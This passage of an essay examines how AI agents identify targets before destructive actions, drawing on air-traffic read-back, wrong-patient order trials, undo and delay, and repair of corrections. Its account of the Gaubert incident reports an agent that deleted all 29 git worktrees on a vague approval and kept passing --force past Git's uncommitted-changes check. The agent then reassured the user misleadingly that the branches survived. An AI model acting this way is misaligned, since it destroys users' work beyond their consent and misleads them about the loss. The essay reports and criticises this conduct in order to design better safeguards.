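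Even the worst of the tower figures compares well with the testers' 13.6%, but controllers have advantages over someone clicking through prompts. Checking is part of their job, they gave the instruction seconds earlier, and the pilot repeats it in the same vocabulary. Most instructions are also short. Instructions with five or more pieces of information made up about 4% of Cardosi's sample but about a quarter of the errors, which is a reason to limit an approval prompt to the few details that identify the target.

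Controllers scrutinized call signs, which identify the aircraft, less closely than they did the instructions. In 29 exchanges, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 62% of these discrepancies went uncorrected. Cardosi found no sign that the call signs these pilots gave belonged to other aircraft on the frequency, and controllers could also rely on the pilot's voice and the flight information in front of them. In a separate case, one aircraft accepted an instruction meant for another, and the controller needed two more transmissions to resolve the confusion.

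Software can help check read-backs. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language model that does this. In one example, a pilot repeated flight number 118 as 1118 and a heading of 330 as 30, and the model correctly marked the read-back as wrong. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites a system that caught 81% of errors in real recordings. A similar program could compare an agent's tool call with the user's request, but if the request was only "cancel my job", it would have little information to check the call against.

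Read-back also has a limit that matters for agents, since it checks only whether the instruction arrived intact. If a controller addresses the wrong aircraft, a correct read-back from that pilot will confirm the mistaken instruction.

### Confirming a patient or re-entering one

Hospitals have tested checks on the choice of target. A doctor who orders a drug by computer may have the wrong patient's record open, and the system will accept the order just as a cluster accepts the wrong job number. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) counted these errors by searching for orders that a clinician had cancelled within 10 minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next 10. Of 223 such events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the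 wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports had previously suggested about nine a year at the average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians in three groups. One group ordered as usual. Another saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm. The re-entry group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of an error by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71).

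Later studies tried other checks. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) made doctors in five emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*). *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a project that again used re-entry, with initials and year of birth. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied a photograph at the top of the record that required no response (*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*). Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) studied photographs in a children's hospital system (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*).

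| Study | What the clinician saw or did | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | Clicked to confirm | 16% (odds) | Yes |
| Adelman and colleagues | Re-entered initials, gender and age | 40% (odds) | Yes |
| Green and colleagues | Confirmed after a forced wait | 30% at first, 24.8% after two years | No |
| *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* | Re-entered initials and birth year | 35% | No |
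| Salmasian and colleagues | Saw a photograph | 43% (odds, adjusted) | No |
| Rzewnicki and colleagues | Saw a photograph | 40% (odds, adjusted) | No |

Results from the non-randomised studies are less certain. In Salmasian and colleagues' study, for example, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph. The raw error rate was 28% lower with a photograph (133 per 100,000 orders, compared with 186 without), and 43% lower after the researchers adjusted for such differences between patients. Most of these studies also used Adelman and colleagues' measure, which misses any error that the clinician never noticed.

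Re-entry probably works better than a click because the right response depends on the patient. Suppose a doctor means to treat Anna Reyes but has Tom Bell's record open. Clicking "confirm" is the same movement for either patient, so the doctor can do it without checking whose record is open. If the doctor types Anna Reyes's initials from memory, the software can detect the mismatch even if the doctor doesn't. Re-entry loses this advantage if the doctor copies the details from the screen.

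Typing also makes people stop and look, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of comparing details. Staff in the 2016 project said the request alone made them notice a wrong patient, before they typed anything. A forced wait and a photograph were also followed by large reductions in errors, although neither required typing. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* describes a later study by Adelman's team, in which a photograph in the banner worked as well as a pop-up with a photograph that clinicians had to click. Being able to recognise the target may therefore matter as much as having to produce its details.

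American guidance has moved in this direction. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that strongly recommends photographs and scanning patients' wristbands. Its summary of recommended practices doesn't mention re-entry. Scanning can also fail, because staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, and the system accepts the scan even though nobody has checked the patient. A user who pastes a job number from the prompt into a confirmation box would defeat the confirmation check in the same way.

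Better names help prevent misidentification before anyone has to check. Many hospitals used to register newborns under names like "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that including the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", cut the odds of a wrong-patient order in one intensive care unit by 36%. Similarly, a storage volume called "customer-bookings-live" would be harder to delete by mistake than one called "postgres-volume-vnwG".

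All these checks take time. Doctors averaged 4.2 seconds on Green and colleagues' confirmation screen, and preventing one error took roughly 1,300 confirmations, or 1.5 hours of their time. Errors were rare, at 2.0 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. For an agent that picks the wrong target more often, the same check would prevent more errors for the same effort.

Before a serious action, an agent's software could ask the user to name the job or project without showing the agent's choice, then compare the user's answer with that choice. The street check that Zhao and colleagues tested on retail accounts works this way. This method suits users who know a distinguishing detail. Someone who can't remember the job's name needs a description they can recognise, such as when it started and what it was working on. The hospital studies don't show how well either method would work with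 agents, but they give good reason to expect both to work better than an "approve" button beside a job number.

### An approval that covered 29 worktrees

An agent can also misread the approval itself. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an accident with Claude Code at the software company Mergify. A worktree is a separate working folder for one branch of a code repository, which lets a programmer keep several tasks in progress. Gaubert had about 30 and asked the agent to remove one whose folder had already disappeared. The agent removed it, mentioned the others, and offered to clean up and remove "the ones you don't need anymore". He replied, "Yeah go ahead."

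Gaubert expected the agent to work out which worktrees were stale and perhaps show him a list. Instead, it ran a loop that removed all 29 remaining worktrees, along with every change he hadn't yet committed to the repository's history.

"Go ahead" doesn't identify any worktrees, so what Gaubert approved depended on the agent's phrase. That phrase was attributive in Donnellan's sense, because it covered whichever worktrees Gaubert no longer needed, and neither he nor the agent had established which those were. Gaubert blames himself and writes that the agent took his words literally. This seems too generous to the agent, because the literal offer covered only the worktrees he didn't need, and the agent also removed the ones he was using.

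Gaubert admits he had been approving the commands Claude Code showed him without reading them. Reading this one would have helped only if he had noticed that its asterisk stood for every folder and that no step selected the stale ones. A list of 29 names would have made the misunderstanding much more obvious.

The agent also disabled a check that didn't depend on anyone's attention. Git, the program that manages the repository, won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes "--force". The first removal needed that option, and the agent kept using it for the rest. Anthropic takes a narrower view of consent in its engineering article, where a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting them in a batch, and approval of one action doesn't establish approval of similar ones.

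### Undo, delay and telling the user

After the deletion, the agent reassured Gaubert that the branches still existed. They did, but they held only his last commits, and the lost work was in the deleted folders. Undo can restore only what a system has saved. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without asking, because users can review those edits through version control. That is reasonable for committed files, but version control would not have saved Gaubert's unfinished work.

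Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but software can delay them. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. The hospital studies suggest that even a short delay could let people catch some mistakes, since clinicians often cancelled a wrong-patient order within 10 minutes. They don't show what share of mistakes people would catch in 10 minutes, because the measure excludes anything corrected later. Clinicians are also at the screen when they place an order, whereas a user who leaves an agent running overnight needs a delay that lasts until morning.

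A delay or an undo button works only if the user reads the agent's report in time and recognises that the target is wrong. If 80% of users read it in time and half of those recognise the mistake, users reverse 40% of wrong actions. For a wrong deletion with a loss *L* of 20, this reduces the average loss to 12, ignoring the effort of reversing it. If asking a question has a loss of 0.1, the confidence an agent needs before it deletes without asking falls only from 0.995 to 0.992, so an undo button that users often fail to press in time does little to justify guessing.

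Telling the user more about the target makes a mistake easier to recognise. A useful report would be "I've cancelled render-final, which you started at 08:15. Your other two jobs are still running. You can restart it from its last checkpoint until 18:00." The name and start time let the user spot a wrong choice, the mention of other jobs shows that the agent had to choose between several, and the deadline lets the user see how long they have to respond.

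Developers shouldn't rely on agents to disclose the other match, since the older agents that Zhao and colleagues gave an undo tool often left it out. The tool that carries out the action could notify the user instead, with details taken from the record. Telling the user afterward can't repair everything. If an agent has emailed a customer's bank details to the wrong person, a quick notice lets the user warn the customer, but the recipient already has the details.

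### "No, I meant the other one"

A user who notices that an agent has cancelled the wrong job may respond with a third-position repair, such as "No, I meant the other one." The agent then has to work out which job the user meant and deal with the mistaken cancellation. If it only cancels the second job, both jobs end up cancelled.

*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives an example from banking. A user says "Transfer 40 to Robert", the system understands "Robin", and the user says "No to Robert". The system should correct the first transfer instead of adding a second. The paper proposes a field in the tool call that marks it as a new transfer or a change to an existing one. This works well while the transfer is waiting for confirmation. If the bank has already paid Robin, editing the record won't bring the money back, and the agent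 has to request its return as a separate step.

Users don't always say "no" when they correct a system. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes DIALOGOS, a 1990s telephone system for railway information. When it asked one caller a yes-or-no question to confirm what it had understood, the caller replied with a statement correcting the mistake. The system had to treat a statement where it expected "yes" or "no" as a sign of misunderstanding. In another call, neither side noticed a mistake about the departure station until the system asked about it several turns later.

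Research on how language models handle such corrections is fairly recent. Balaraman and colleagues (2023) collected Repair-QA, a dataset of third-position repairs in question answering, and found that GPT-3 models handled them poorly until they had seen examples. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) extended the problem to physical objects. In its benchmark, a model with vision receives an instruction about blocks, its own wrong answer and the user's correction, and must mark the right place in the picture. This task is closer to correcting an agent that chose the wrong job or file, because the correction changes what the user's words refer to and leaves the rest of the instruction as it was.

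Those models are now old. But when a user corrects an agent, the earlier mistake is still in the conversation, and Laban and colleagues found that models tend to rely on their own earlier attempts. The agent may drop the rejected record but keep the assumption that led it to choose that record.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) deals with this problem directly. Suppose an agent looking for the right Alex has inferred that Alex is on the launch team and works in London, and the user rejects its choice. One of those inferences may be wrong. If the agent keeps the wrong one, it will go on excluding the right person, and if it discards both, it loses a useful clue. The paper looks for a repair policy *π* that minimises the expected number of further interactions:

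E[*N*(*π*; *μ*) | *O*]

Here *N* is the number of interactions before the agent *μ* settles on the correct target, or infinity if it never does, and *O* is what has happened in the conversation so far. The method scores each inference by how likely it is to be wrong and starts with the most suspect. It can then do one of three things:

- Keep everything it has inferred and carry on.
- Verify the inference by asking the user, for example "Is Alex in London?", and drop it if the answer is no.
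- Mask the inference, which means dropping it without asking.

Masking avoids a question but may discard correct information. Verifying takes one interaction. The answer is always reliable in the paper's set-up, but a real user's answer might not be.

Counting interactions is a suitable measure for a search, where a wrong guess only prolongs the conversation. If each guess deletes something, the agent should also consider the damage a second mistake would do. "The other one" is clear enough when the user has two jobs and knows which one the agent cancelled. If there are three, it could mean either of the remaining two, so the agent should restore the first job if it can and confirm the name of the next before cancelling it.
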